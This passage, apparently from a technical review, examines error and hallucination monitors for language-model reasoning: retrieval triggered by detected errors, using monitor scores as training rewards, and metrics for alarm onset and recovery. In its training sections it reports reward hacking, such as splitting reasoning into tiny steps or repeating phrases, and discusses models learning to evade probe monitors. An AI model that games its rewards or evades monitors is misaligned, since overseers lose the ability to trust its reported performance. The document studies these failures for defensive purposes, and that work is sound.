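| Never | 22 | 28.3 | 64 | 0 |
| Once, before answering | 26 | 29.3 | 65 | 1 |
| After every sentence | 38 | 29.1 | 62 | 3.4 to 9.6 |
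| At uncertain tokens | 24 | 25.2 | 60 | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| At suspect entities (DRAD) | 39 | 33.9 | 76 | 0.5 to 1.4 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require linking two facts, DRAD did about as well as a method that searches after every sentence, while making roughly a seventh as many searches. On the other two tests it did clearly better than every alternative, with only about one search for every two questions. Su and colleagues acknowledge that because DRAD relies on uncertainty to detect errors, it is weaker at catching those that the model learned in training and states with confidence.

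DioR (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces these uncertainty rules with two trained classifiers. The first predicts from the question whether the model will get it wrong, and if so, the system searches before the model writes anything. The second scores each token during generation, and when it flags one, the system cuts the text and searches. DioR also searches in rounds, using new terms from the first documents to find the next ones.

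Compared with no retrieval, DioR raised Llama-2-7B's exact-match scores from 14.6% to 26.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 18.4% to 27.4% on HotpotQA and from 13.9% to 20.1% on IIRC. On StrategyQA, the score was 65.9% either way. DRAD gained 12 points on the same dataset, but with a different model and different prompts, so a team can't assume either result will carry over to its own system.

The classifier that runs during generation contributed more than the one that runs before generation. When the researchers replaced the during-generation classifier with a rule that searched whenever a token's probability fell below 0.5, exact match dropped by 2.7 to 5.1 points on the three harder datasets. Removing the earlier classifier lowered exact match by only 0.8 to 1.0 points.

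Both studies therefore show that the complete system can beat an uninterrupted model. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from the retrieved documents, because neither study includes a baseline that cuts the text at the same place and regenerates it without them. If such a baseline did nearly as well, a team could skip the search.

### Harm from unnecessary interventions

Several of these experiments also show the effect of intervening in the wrong places. Guo, Yang and colleagues ran a version of DSVD without its trained detector. Instead, it rolled back whenever the second most probable token was at least roughly 70% as probable as the first, a sign that the model was undecided. This version did worse than greedy decoding in 12 of 15 comparisons. Most of the losses were below one point, but Llama-2's score on TruthfulQA fell from 31.9% to 29.2%.

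Searching at uncertain tokens caused similar damage. In Su and colleagues' tests, it lowered results on two of the three datasets compared with no search, though they allowed only one revision per sentence, which puts this method at a disadvantage. In the DioR experiments, FLARE, a system of the same type, scored below the model without retrieval on all four datasets, but by only 0.3 points on two of them.

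False rejections can also stop a system from answering, and they add up over a long answer. When HalluCana applied its second classifier at every token instead of only at uncertain ones, the share of requests it answered fell from 48.6% to 16.4% on the development set.

The danger could be greater for reasoning models, because their useful text often contains doubt. If a monitor mistakes the correction at step 6 of the pencil problem for an error, deleting that step would remove the correction and leave the wrong total in the model's input. Only recording the alarm would do no damage, and a neutral request to check would at least keep the right total in the input.

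None of the four systems was designed for long chains of thought, and their tests used ordinary models that seldom recheck their own work. Letting such a model continue is a weak alternative because it would correct few of its errors. The early-exit experiments in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* suggest that a reasoning model may recover much more often, which makes waiting more attractive. A good starting policy for hidden reasoning is therefore to wait a few steps and then roll back to the flagged step, as *Catch It Where It Happens* does, with a short note about the mistake. Stopping altogether makes sense mainly when another attempt is unlikely to succeed or the model is about to do something irreversible.

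Any intervention can improve overall accuracy while spoiling many answers that would have been correct. A gain of two percentage points could mean that the system repaired two answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or that it repaired 20 and spoiled 18. In the second case, a better monitor or a milder intervention could recover many of the 18. A team can distinguish the two cases by saving the model's state at each alarm and continuing from it both with and without the intervention.

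## Using monitor scores as rewards when training the model

A monitor's scores can also help train the model it monitors. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same problem and a reward function scores them. An update then makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more probable and those in low-scoring ones less so. Training for reasoning models usually rewards only the final answer. Rewarding each step as well can show where a response went wrong, but some step rewards also teach the model not to correct itself.

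### Returns for the pencil problem

The simplest way to turn a step's error score s_t into a reward is to charge for it, so that r_t = −w s_t for some weight w. The return at step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

At each step, the update compares the return, which excludes rewards from earlier steps, with an average over other responses. A penalty at step 3 therefore doesn't change the incentive to correct the error at step 6.

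Take three responses to the pencil problem. In the first, the model makes no mistake and reaches 23 in five steps. The second is the original eight-step chain, with the error at step 3 and the correction at step 6. The third is the same up to step 5, but at step 6 the model rounds 22.3 down, answers 22 and stops. These are the total rewards:

| Reward | No error | Corrected | Not corrected | Gain from correcting |
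|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right final answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 for each step that introduces an error | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 for each step while an error stands | 0 | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| 1 for each step before the first error, then 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 for each step from the first error onwards | 0 | −6 | −4 | −2 |

Only the first and third rewards encourage the model to correct itself. The third is unreliable, because the model could also reduce its penalty by giving a wrong answer at step 5. The last reward discourages correction, because correcting adds two steps and each one subtracts a point.

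In practice, developers often combine a step reward with a reward for the final answer. If a right answer earns 1 and each step in the third row costs 0.1, the three responses earn 1, 0.7 and −0.4, which is a sensible ranking. With the last row's penalty they earn 1, 0.4 and −0.4, so correcting still pays. It pays less in longer chains, however. If correcting takes k more steps than giving up, and succeeds with probability q, then it is worthwhile only when

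q > wk

When w is 0.1, a correction that needs two extra steps raises the expected reward if it works more than 20% of the time, but one that needs 20 extra steps never raises it.

### Looking for errors only in failed responses

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, avoid this problem by looking for errors only when the final answer is wrong. A process reward model scores the steps of the failed response, and the first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first error. The model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer. For a wrong answer, it receives a smaller reward, usually 0.5, for the steps before the first error and nothing for the rest.

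Suppose that the corrected and uncorrected responses above are the only two in the group and that all their steps are equally long. Every step of the corrected response gets a credit of 1. In the uncorrected response, steps 1 and 2 get 0.5 and steps 3 to 6 get 0, for an average of 0.17. The average of the two responses is 0.58, and subtracting it gives each step's advantage, which sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages it:

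| Steps | Corrected response | Uncorrected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (sound) | +0.42 | −0.08 |
| 3 to 5 (error and its consequences) | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| 6 onwards | +0.42 | −0.58 |

The update encourages the correction at step 6 and discourages rounding down. Rewarding only the final answer would have much the same effect, with +0.5 for every step of the corrected response and −0.5 for every step of the other. The main difference is that sound early steps escape most of the blame for a later error. (For an instruction-tuned model, Liu and colleagues also raise any negative advantage on those steps to zero.)

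A genuine correction still gets a penalty if the model then makes a second mistake and answers wrongly. In the earlier example of 200 errors, this would affect 16 of the 60 revisions.

The gains in accuracy are modest but consistent. Three Qwen3 models averaged 35.4%, 38.0% and 44.8% across eight mathematical benchmarks, compared with 33.7%, 36.6% and 42.9% after standard training on final answers. Part of the gain came from a change in how the method normalises rewards. Training on final answers with the same change reached 34.0%, 37.0% and 43.3%, so the credit given to sound steps accounts for the remaining 1.0 to 1.5 points.

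The method also works with a fairly inaccurate monitor. On 1,700 failed solutions from ProcessBench, the reward model placed the first error correctly in 63% of cases, too early in 25% and too late in 7%, and found no error in the rest. Placing the error too late is worse than placing it too early, because it rewards an incorrect step rather than only withholding credit from some correct ones.

### A reward that can only fall

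Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, applies its step reward to every response, including those with right answers. The reward model estimates h_t, the probability that step t puts the reasoning into a "wrong state" if all the steps before it were sound. The reward for the step is

r_t = log(1 − h_t)

and the running score for the reasoning so far is

S_t = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_t)

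Each factor is at most 1, so the running score can never rise. If h is 0.9 at step 3 of the pencil problem and 0.02 at every other step, step 3 lowers the natural log of the score by 2.30 and each other step lowers it by 0.02. From step 6 onwards, correcting the error lowers it by 0.06 and rounding down lowers it by 0.02, so the model gains nothing by correcting.

CRM defines a wrong state as one from which the model can no longer reach the right answer, so an error that the model later corrects doesn't qualify. If the model makes an error at step 3 and recovers in 40 of 100 chains, h should be about 0.6 at that step and the running score about 0.4. If the model then corrects the error at step 6, the score should return almost to 1, but the formula doesn't allow this.

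The measurements nevertheless show more reflection when Qwen2.5-Math-7B is trained with CRM. The researchers counted how often nine expressions, including "wait", "recheck", "let's verify" and "however", appeared per 1,000 tokens of output. The count rose steadily during training, and so did accuracy on MATH500. With an ordinary process reward model, or one that learns to rank steps, the count hardly grew and accuracy collapsed early.

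One possible explanation is that the reward model scores finished steps, which the researchers separate at blank lines. A model that writes "14 × 2 is 24. Wait, it's 28" in a single paragraph has completed a sound step and may avoid the penalty. The reward would then encourage immediate corrections but not those made several steps later.

The final accuracy figures are also encouraging. Each column below gives the percentage of problems solved after training with a different reward:

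| Benchmark | Ordinary step scores | CRM | Final answer | CRM and final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 80.4 |
| Minerva Math | 36.3 | 40.0 | 38.6 | 43.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.5 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 42.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 16.6 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 72.5 |

CRM beat the final-answer reward on all six benchmarks, even though it didn't check answers during this training. The AIME sets are too small for their results to be strong evidence. The apparent fall from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024 when the researchers added the final-answer reward is a difference of only three problems.

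### Fewer errors or fewer corrections

Neither accuracy nor a count of reflective words can tell us whether training has made a model worse at correcting itself. Suppose that before training, the model makes an error in 50 of 100 chains and corrects 20 of them. If every other chain without an uncorrected error ends well, it answers 70 problems correctly. Here are two possible results of training:

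| | Chains with an error | Corrected | Recovery rate | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 20 | 40% | 70 |
| After training, case A | 30 | 12 | 40% | 82 |
| After training, case B | 30 | 6 | 20% | 76 |

In both cases, accuracy improves and the number of corrections falls. In case A, the model is as good at correcting itself as before but has less to correct. In case B, it has lost half of that ability. The word count could rise in either case, since models often write "however" or "let's check" when nothing is wrong.

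Liu and colleagues leave the reward for successful corrections almost unchanged, so their method probably reduces errors without changing the recovery rate much. CRM's effect on recovery is harder to predict, because its formula gives no credit for late corrections, yet training with it has been found to increase reflective language. A direct test would insert the same errors into chains from the model before and after training, then compare how often each version recovers. In case B, the monitor would have to intervene sooner.

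### Rewarding the correction itself

A developer can also reward correction directly. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) describes an early method for this, called SCoRe. The model attempts a problem twice and earns a bonus if the second attempt is better than the first. Because a model can also earn this bonus by making its first attempt worse, SCoRe begins with a stage of training that keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. Later reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to revise their work within a single response, mainly from rewards for the final answer.

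A final-answer reward works less well for long factual responses, which contain many separate claims and have no single answer to check. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use probes instead. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, on requests for detailed factual text:

1. One probe finds the claims in the model's text, and a second estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.
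2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model sees it in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. It then writes a short statement to that effect.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. They learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.
4. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original model, one for legibility and one for keeping to the subject.

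The reward depends on whether the intervention resolves the false claim, so a confident replacement that is also false should score badly. Because the monitor shows the model which claim to reconsider, the model's revision is prompted correction rather than self-correction.

After training, the monitor caught 56% of the model's hallucinations. Of those, the model correctly fixed 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Out of every 100 hallucinations, about 12 were fixed, 20 retracted, 24 caught but mishandled and 44 missed. These results use the best of 32 interventions for each flagged claim, selected using the reward probes.

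The best guide to how often the monitor flags true claims is its precision, which was 85% when the system placed the interventions in the text. About one flagged claim in seven was therefore true. If 20% of all claims were false, these figures would mean that the monitor flagged about 2.5% of the true ones, rising to about 6.6% if 40% were false. Roughly 93% to 98% of true claims would then go unflagged, and the model could still choose to maintain those that were flagged. However, the two reward probes score only retractions and corrections, so training may give the model little practice at defending a true claim.

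Overall, hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model writing fewer hallucinations in the first place, while 13 came from the interventions resolving false claims and 35 from their effect on later text. The model seems to write more carefully after retracting a claim. Using the same monitor and interventions with the original model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so a team could get about half of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

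The improvement had few obvious side effects. Without interventions in its text, the trained model made 63.4 claims per response, compared with 63.6 for the original. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, but most other benchmark scores barely changed. Prasad and colleagues also saw a few responses degenerate after repeated or severe interventions.

### False statements in right answers

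A final-answer reward encourages correction, but it also encourages everything the model wrote before the correction. In the worked example above, the false total at step 3 of the corrected response had the same advantage (+0.42) as the correction.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models learn the false statements they make while reaching correct answers. They trained six open models on two sets of factual questions, rewarding only the final answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked the models' reasoning against a source text or web pages and judged that between 25% and 55% of the sentences contained a false statement.

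The researchers took false statements from responses with right answers and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. If a model had written that Mount Everest is in Arizona, the question would ask where Everest is and offer Arizona among other wrong locations. Choosing Arizona counted as recalling the hallucination. They then compared how often the model chose the hallucinated answer before and after the update that rewarded the response.

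Recall of the rewarded statements rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, while recall of false statements from questions the models never trained on rose by only 0.17 points. The effect appeared in all six models and on both sets of questions, and a further round of training generally didn't remove it.

On TriviaQA, recall rose almost as much for statements the model had retracted (about 3.8 points on average) as for those it had not (about 3.9 points). A model can therefore correct its answer and still become more likely to repeat the false statement later.

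Harder questions produced stronger memorisation. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this follows from the training algorithm, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. When only one response in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with about 0.4 for each correct response when seven are right. Training therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in a rare correct response.

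The models also became less likely to reject false options. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with "None of the above", the share of questions on which models chose it fell by 7.23 points after the rewarding update. Penalising departures from the original model, a common precaution, reduced memorisation by only about half a point.

The study has two important limits. First, choosing a false statement from a list isn't the same as volunteering it, although the models also assigned the rewarded statements a higher probability when the researchers measured this directly. Second, the comparison statements came from different questions, so some of the gap could come from training on the subject rather than rewarding the particular statement. False statements from wrong answers to the same questions would be a closer comparison.

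Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalising every false statement could suppress the exploration and backtracking that help models reason. A milder approach would use monitor scores to set the advantage to zero on false statements in successful responses. In the pencil problem, steps 3 to 5 would have no effect on the update while steps 6 to 8 kept their +0.42, so training would reinforce the correction but not the mistake. This would require accurate scores, because a monitor that wrongly flagged step 6 as an error would remove the reward for the correction.

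### What training does to the monitor

A monitor can lose accuracy when its scores become rewards, even if the model never learns to deceive it. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 80. Training eliminates 90% of the errors that the monitor catches and none of the 20 that it misses. The model now makes 28 errors, of which the monitor catches eight. The monitor's recall has dropped from 80% to 29% because the remaining errors are mostly the kind it misses.

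During training, a model can also learn new ways to raise its score. In an early version of the method Liu and colleagues tested, the model earned a reward for all the text before the first error. It learned to divide its reasoning into tiny steps, which kept more text out of the step that contained the error. The revised reward leaves out a stretch as long as the question from the end of the error-free text. This slowed the growth in steps and raised average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4%. In one example, the model trained with the early reward took 26 numbered steps to solve a problem that a model trained with the revised reward solved in four.

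The failures in the CRM experiments were more severe. With the two rival reward models, rewards rose quickly while the responses filled with repeated phrases and accuracy fell. A repeated phrase may contain no error, so a reward model that scores each step separately can keep rewarding it.

Training also changes the model's weights, which could shift its activations until a probe on them no longer detects a false statement, even if the text looks the same. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applying the reward probes to the copy's activations. The copy gives the same activations for the same text throughout training, but the model could still learn wording that misleads the probes.

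They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. For each flagged claim, the probes chose the best of 32 interventions, first using the frozen copy's activations and then the trained model's. Both sets of activations led to essentially the same shares of successful fixes and retractions. According to Gemini, success rates also rose during training, which suggests that the model was learning to write better interventions and not just to get higher probe scores.

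This is reassuring, but the test was fairly mild. It used a single training run of 360 steps, and the frozen copy removed any direct benefit from changing the activations. The same Gemini-based process supplied the probes' training labels, so it could make the same mistakes as the probes. The reward also didn't depend directly on the two probes that find hallucinations, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate they would remain if it did. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might make evasion easier than learning the intended behaviour. A team that uses a monitor for rewards should therefore keep a second one out of training and check both against fresh labels as the model changes.

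## Testing a monitor for both speed and recovery

A useful monitor raises an alarm soon after an error, keeps it on while the error remains, and turns it off once the model has recovered. Most published tests measure how well the monitor's scores separate wrong steps from correct ones, averaged over all steps, which doesn't show whether the alarm starts and stops at the right times.

### What accuracy and AUC leave out

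Here are three imaginary monitors on the pencil problem, where the error stands from step 3 to step 5:

| Alarm on at steps | Fault | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Comes on two steps late | 75% |
| 3 to 7 | Stays on for two steps after the correction | 75% |
| 1 to 5 | Comes on two steps before any error | 75% |

All three classify six of the eight steps correctly, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. In longer chains, the faults barely lower accuracy. A monitor with a two-step delay in a chain of 32 steps is still 94% accurate.

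AUC has the same weakness because it compares wrong steps with sound ones regardless of their order. Suppose an error remains uncorrected from step 11 to step 30, and a monitor gives the first three wrong steps the same score as the sound ones, then scores the other 17 higher. Its AUC is 0.925, although it detects the error three steps late. If the error lasts only from step 3 to step 5 and the monitor keeps the score high for three steps after the correction, the AUC is 0.944. Itkin notes that a detector can get a high AUC over all tokens by being right about the average token, while a reader depends on how it reacts at the onset.

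De Negri and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis in hospital patients. Its AUROC was 0.87 across all its predictions, but fell to 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment. The model seems to have been partly reacting to the clinicians' suspicions. A hallucination monitor could similarly get a good AUROC by reacting to the confusion that follows an error.

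A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at the threshold a team will use. One monitor Gao tested on software agents had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, the detector with the highest AUROC took an average of 271.9 steps to raise its alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in the validation data, so its scores had to rise a long way before the alarm went off.

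### Eight metrics for onset and recovery

Lu and colleagues propose eight metrics that track the prefix score through each chain. In the formulas below, c_t is the prefix score at step t, the alarm is active when c_t is above 0.5, and the labels are recoverable prefix labels. T is the last step, "on" is the first step labelled 1, and "rec" is the step at which the label returns to 0.

| Group | Metric | Formula |
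|---|---|---|
| Response to onset | Onset jump | c_on − c_(on−1) |
| | Detection lag | Smallest k ≥ 0 for which c_(on+k) > 0.5, or T − on + 1 if there is none |
| | Immediate capture rate | Chains with a lag of 0 ÷ all chains with an error |
| Response to correction | Drop at correction | c_(rec−1) − c_rec |
| | Lingering time | Number of consecutive steps, starting at rec, with c_t > 0.5 |
| | Healed within three steps | 1 if the lowest of c_rec, c_(rec+1) and c_(rec+2) is below 0.5, otherwise 0 |
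| | Recovery score | 1 − the average c_t over steps after "on" with the label 0 |
| False alarms | False-alarm length | Average length of unbroken runs with c_t > 0.5 and the label 0 |

(Lu and colleagues call the onset jump "snap magnitude" and the drop at correction "brake strength".)

These metrics can separate monitors with similar AUCs. Lu and colleagues report that the probe that averages activations over the whole prefix nearly matches their own probe's AUC across all steps but does much worse on the dynamic metrics. They report those metrics on a scale from 0 to 100, so a team can't work out from them how many steps late an alarm will be.

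No single metric is safe to use alone, because a useless monitor can do well on several of them. Here are the results on the pencil problem for a monitor whose score never changes:

| Metric | Score always 0.1 | Score always 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Onset jump | 0 | 0 |
| Detection lag | 6 steps | 0 steps |
| Immediate capture | No | Yes |
| Drop at correction | 0 | 0 |
| Lingering time | 0 steps | 3 steps |
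| Healed within three steps | Yes | No |
| Recovery score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| False-alarm length | No false alarms | 2.5 steps |

A monitor that never raises an alarm gets excellent results on three of the four correction metrics, because it has no alarm to withdraw. A team should therefore calculate lingering time and healing only for chains where the alarm was on just before the correction.

The recovery score should likewise be averaged only over chains in which the model recovers. Lu and colleagues set the score to 0.5 for any chain with no sound steps after the onset. If the model recovers in only 20 of 100 chains with errors, a monitor that scores 0.9 on those 20 averages 0.58 overall, and one that scores 0.2 averages 0.44. Including the other 80 chains reduces the gap between the two monitors from 0.7 to 0.14.

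Detection lag can also make a miss look better than a slow catch. If the monitor misses an error that begins at step 30 of 32, the lag is three steps. If an error begins at step 3 and the alarm comes at step 13, the lag is ten. Results therefore need to include the share of errors caught alongside the lag.

False-alarm length does not measure the number of false alarms. Ten separate one-step alarms score better than a single three-step alarm, even though they would interrupt the model ten times.

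### The Descartes chain, step by step

The chain about Descartes shows how the metrics work on real scores. It has 30 steps, numbered from 0. In the published labels, the onset is at step 15 and the recovery is at step 22.

| Step | Prefix label | Prefix score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 22 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 23 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.84 |
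| 25 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 26 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 27 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 28 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 29 | 0 | 0.71 |

These scores give the following results:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Onset jump | 0.46 − 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Detection lag | Onset at step 15, alarm at step 16 | 1 step |
| Immediate capture | The lag isn't 0 | No |
| Drop at correction | 0.88 − 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Lingering time | Steps 22 to 29 | 8 steps |
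| Healed within three steps | 0.87, 0.86 and 0.84 are all above 0.5 | No |
| Recovery score | 1 − 0.79 | 0.21 |
| False-alarm length | One run, from step 22 to step 29 | 8 steps |

The monitor reacted quickly to the error but barely to the correction, so a system that blocked flagged answers would have withheld the correct dates. Lu and colleagues describe the score's fall from 0.87 to 0.71 as a notable downward trend. At that rate, about 0.023 per step, the model would have needed roughly ten more sound steps to clear the alarm.

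The last row repeats the lingering time because an alarm that outlasts a correction also counts as a false alarm. Calculating false-alarm length separately on error-free chains would show how often the monitor flags reasoning with no earlier error.

The result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.76, the alarm would still come on at step 16 but would clear at step 27, before the answer. In the chain about the golfers, however, the score rose only to 0.69 at the labelled onset and 0.72 three steps later, so the same threshold would delay that alarm by more than three steps. The team should therefore compute the metrics with the threshold it will use, and choose that threshold on other chains.

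### An early warning or a false alarm

By the published labels, the alarm at step 12 of the golf chain is false, because the onset is at step 24. Lu and colleagues' commentary treats it as an early warning that could allow a system to intervene before the reasoning collapses. The two readings give different results:

| Measure | Onset at step 24, as labelled | Onset at step 12, as in the commentary |
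|---|---|---|
| Onset jump | 0.69 − 0.45 = 0.24 | 0.52 − 0.24 = 0.28 |
| Detection lag | 0 steps | 0 steps |
| False alarm at steps 12 and 13 | Yes | No |
| Alarm off while the error stands | No | Yes, at steps 15 to 23 |

At the onset in step 24, the score rose by the same amount as in the Descartes chain, but here the alarm came on immediately because the score was already 0.45 before the jump. The size of a jump is therefore hard to interpret without the starting score.

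The last row shows a fault that none of the eight metrics measures. If the error really began at step 12, the monitor detected it immediately but then withdrew the alarm for about nine steps while the error remained. Detection lag stops counting at the first alarm, and the correction metrics apply only after the label returns to 0. A test of monitors that can withdraw alarms should therefore also report how often they do so too soon.

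Step 12 contains a false claim, so the label is probably wrong. To settle such cases, a team can have an annotator who hasn't seen the scores judge each step that triggered an early alarm. It can also count alarms at the same positions in error-free chains. If the monitor raises an alarm in 20% of chains during the 12 steps before an onset, and in 18% of error-free chains at the same positions, the early alarms give almost no warning.

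### Giving credit only at the onset

*HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter rule. Its benchmark covers household tasks and is aimed at robots that assist people with cognitive impairments. In one episode, a person making instant coffee uses a fork instead of a spoon and never stirs the cup. The monitor receives the task name, a description of the starting scene and the actions so far, then outputs the probability that an error occurs at the current step.

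The benchmark has 20,000 computer-generated episodes, 12,000 of them with errors. Only the step at which an error first becomes observable counts as positive. Every later step counts as negative, even if the error's consequences persist, so a late alarm counts as a false alarm. If the same rule applied to the Descartes chain, the monitor would miss the one positive step, step 15, and raise false alarms at all 14 steps from 16 to 29. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, the monitor is one step late and then correct for six steps.

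Wang and colleagues report several measures for each monitor. Whole-episode AUROC uses only the highest score in each episode, so the timing of an alarm doesn't affect it. Onset-step AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, scores each step under the strict rule. The last four columns below use an alarm threshold of 0.5. Alarm timing covers the 175 test episodes in which an error became observable before the task ended.

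| Monitor | Whole-episode AUROC | Onset-step AUPRC | Early (%) | On target (%) | Missed (%) | Correct episodes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.036 | 89 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| CUSUM on unusual pairs of actions | 0.645 | 0.039 | 77 | 7 | 6 | 81 |
| Re-planner, which compares actions with a computed plan | 0.887 | 0.379 | 75 | 5 | 10 | 62 |
| Sequence network | 0.496 | 0.376 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 10 |
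| Scene-graph transformer | 0.778 | 0.656 | 4 | 38 | 52 | 12 |
| People (60 episodes) | 0.967 | 0.748 | 15 | 73 | 12 | 17 |

The re-planner has the highest whole-episode AUROC of the automatic monitors, but it raises its first alarm before the error in three-quarters of the episodes and flags 62% of the correct episodes. Most of its apparent skill comes from a check after the person has declared the task finished, which alone gives an AUROC of 0.802. The scene-graph transformer, a network that takes the state of the room and each action as input, has a lower whole-episode AUROC but is far more useful during the task, since about 80% of its first alarms come exactly when the error begins.

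The sequence network shows why a test needs a fixed threshold as well as a ranking measure. Its onset-step AUPRC is ten times that of random scores, but at a threshold of 0.5 it misses 99% of the errors because its scores rarely get that high.

The onset-only rule suits a robot that has to prompt someone at the moment of the mistake. It doesn't suit a prefix score, which should stay high until the model corrects the error. None of the measures covers recovery. For reasoning, a team could apply the onset-only rule to the step score and Lu and colleagues' metrics to the prefix score.

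Wang and colleagues define an error's onset as the earliest step at which someone could identify it from the actions so far. If someone making coffee forgets to stir it, the error begins only when they declare the task finished, because until then they might still stir it. This definition is worth copying in a reasoning test because the test then wouldn't penalise a monitor for failing to use information that appeared later.

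### A test with three groups of chains

A test should separate chains with no error, chains with an error that the model corrects, and chains with an error that persists to the answer. Chains in which the model tries to correct an error but fails belong in the last group. They are especially useful for checking whether the monitor withdraws its alarm just because the model has written "wait".

The test chains should come from the model's ordinary output, so corrected errors may be scarce. If the model makes an error in 30% of chains and corrects a third of them, the team needs about 1,000 chains to find 100 with corrected errors. With 100 chains in a group, a result of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. The team should set the monitor's threshold before the test, using other chains.

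Here are some invented results for a latched monitor and a withdrawable one, with 100 chains in each group:

| Group | Measure | Latched | Withdrawable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Alarm at any point | 10 | 10 |
| | Alarm on at the answer | 10 | 3 |
| Corrected error | Alarm between onset and correction | 80 | 70 |
| | Alarm on at the answer | 82 | 15 |
| Persistent error | Alarm after onset | 90 | 85 |
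| | Average delay, with misses counted | 2.0 steps | 2.8 steps |
| | Alarm on at the answer | 90 | 76 |

If the delay measure excluded missed errors, a monitor could look faster by missing the errors that take longest to detect. The monitor that can withdraw alarms catches 85 persistent errors, but only 76 are still flagged when the model gives its answer, so it clears nine alarms too soon.

Equal groups make the test precise, but ordinary use has a different mix. Suppose 1,000 real chains include 700 with no error, 100 with a corrected error and 200 with a persistent one, and the answer is wrong only in the last group. If the system blocks every answer given while an alarm is on, the latched monitor blocks 152 right answers and lets 20 wrong ones through, while the withdrawable monitor blocks 36 right answers and lets 48 wrong ones through. The latched monitor is the better choice if letting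 a wrong answer through is more than about four times as harmful as blocking a right one.

For someone reading the text live, the alarm's speed matters more than whether it is on when the model answers, and the latched monitor is slightly faster. A team should decide how the system will use the alarms before combining the groups into one score.

The same test should include two baselines. One raises alarms at random, at the same rate as the monitor. The other scores each step only by its number, since later steps are more likely to rest on an error. If the monitor barely beats the second baseline, it may have learned little about the reasoning.

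### Running the same prompts with and without intervention

Good detection doesn't show that acting on the alarms improves the answers. Lu and colleagues didn't test any intervention. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without intervention, but they used agents with tools rather than plain chains of thought.

Their monitor, a small language model, predicted from each step whether the agent would fail the task. Its AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tried each response with and without a correction for overconfidence in the monitor's predictions, which makes four versions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without intervention,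 followed by the result for the best of the four:

| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that link several facts) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 64.0 → 38.5 |
| GAIA (research tasks with tools) | 18.9 → 14.5 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 46.7 → 16.7 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.8 → 8.6 | 14.7 → 15.8 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

Choosing the best of four versions biases the results in the interventions' favour, yet they still did not help on HotPotQA or GAIA. The 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld has a p-value of 0.014, but it is weak evidence because it is the largest of 12 comparisons on those tasks. Vasudev and colleagues treat it as indicating the direction of the effect, not its precise size.

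To explain the results, they count two kinds of change. Let f be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, u the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = f × u − (1 − f) × d

and the intervention helps only when

f > d / (u + d)

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the failure rate without intervention (f) was 89%. The intervention rescued about 12% of the tasks that would have failed (u) and disrupted about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, it helps only if f is above 82%, so the formula predicts a gain here, of about 4.5 points. For MiniMax, d was 7.3 times as large as u, so the break-even failure rate was 88%. MiniMax failed only 36% of the HotPotQA tasks, so the large loss there is expected.

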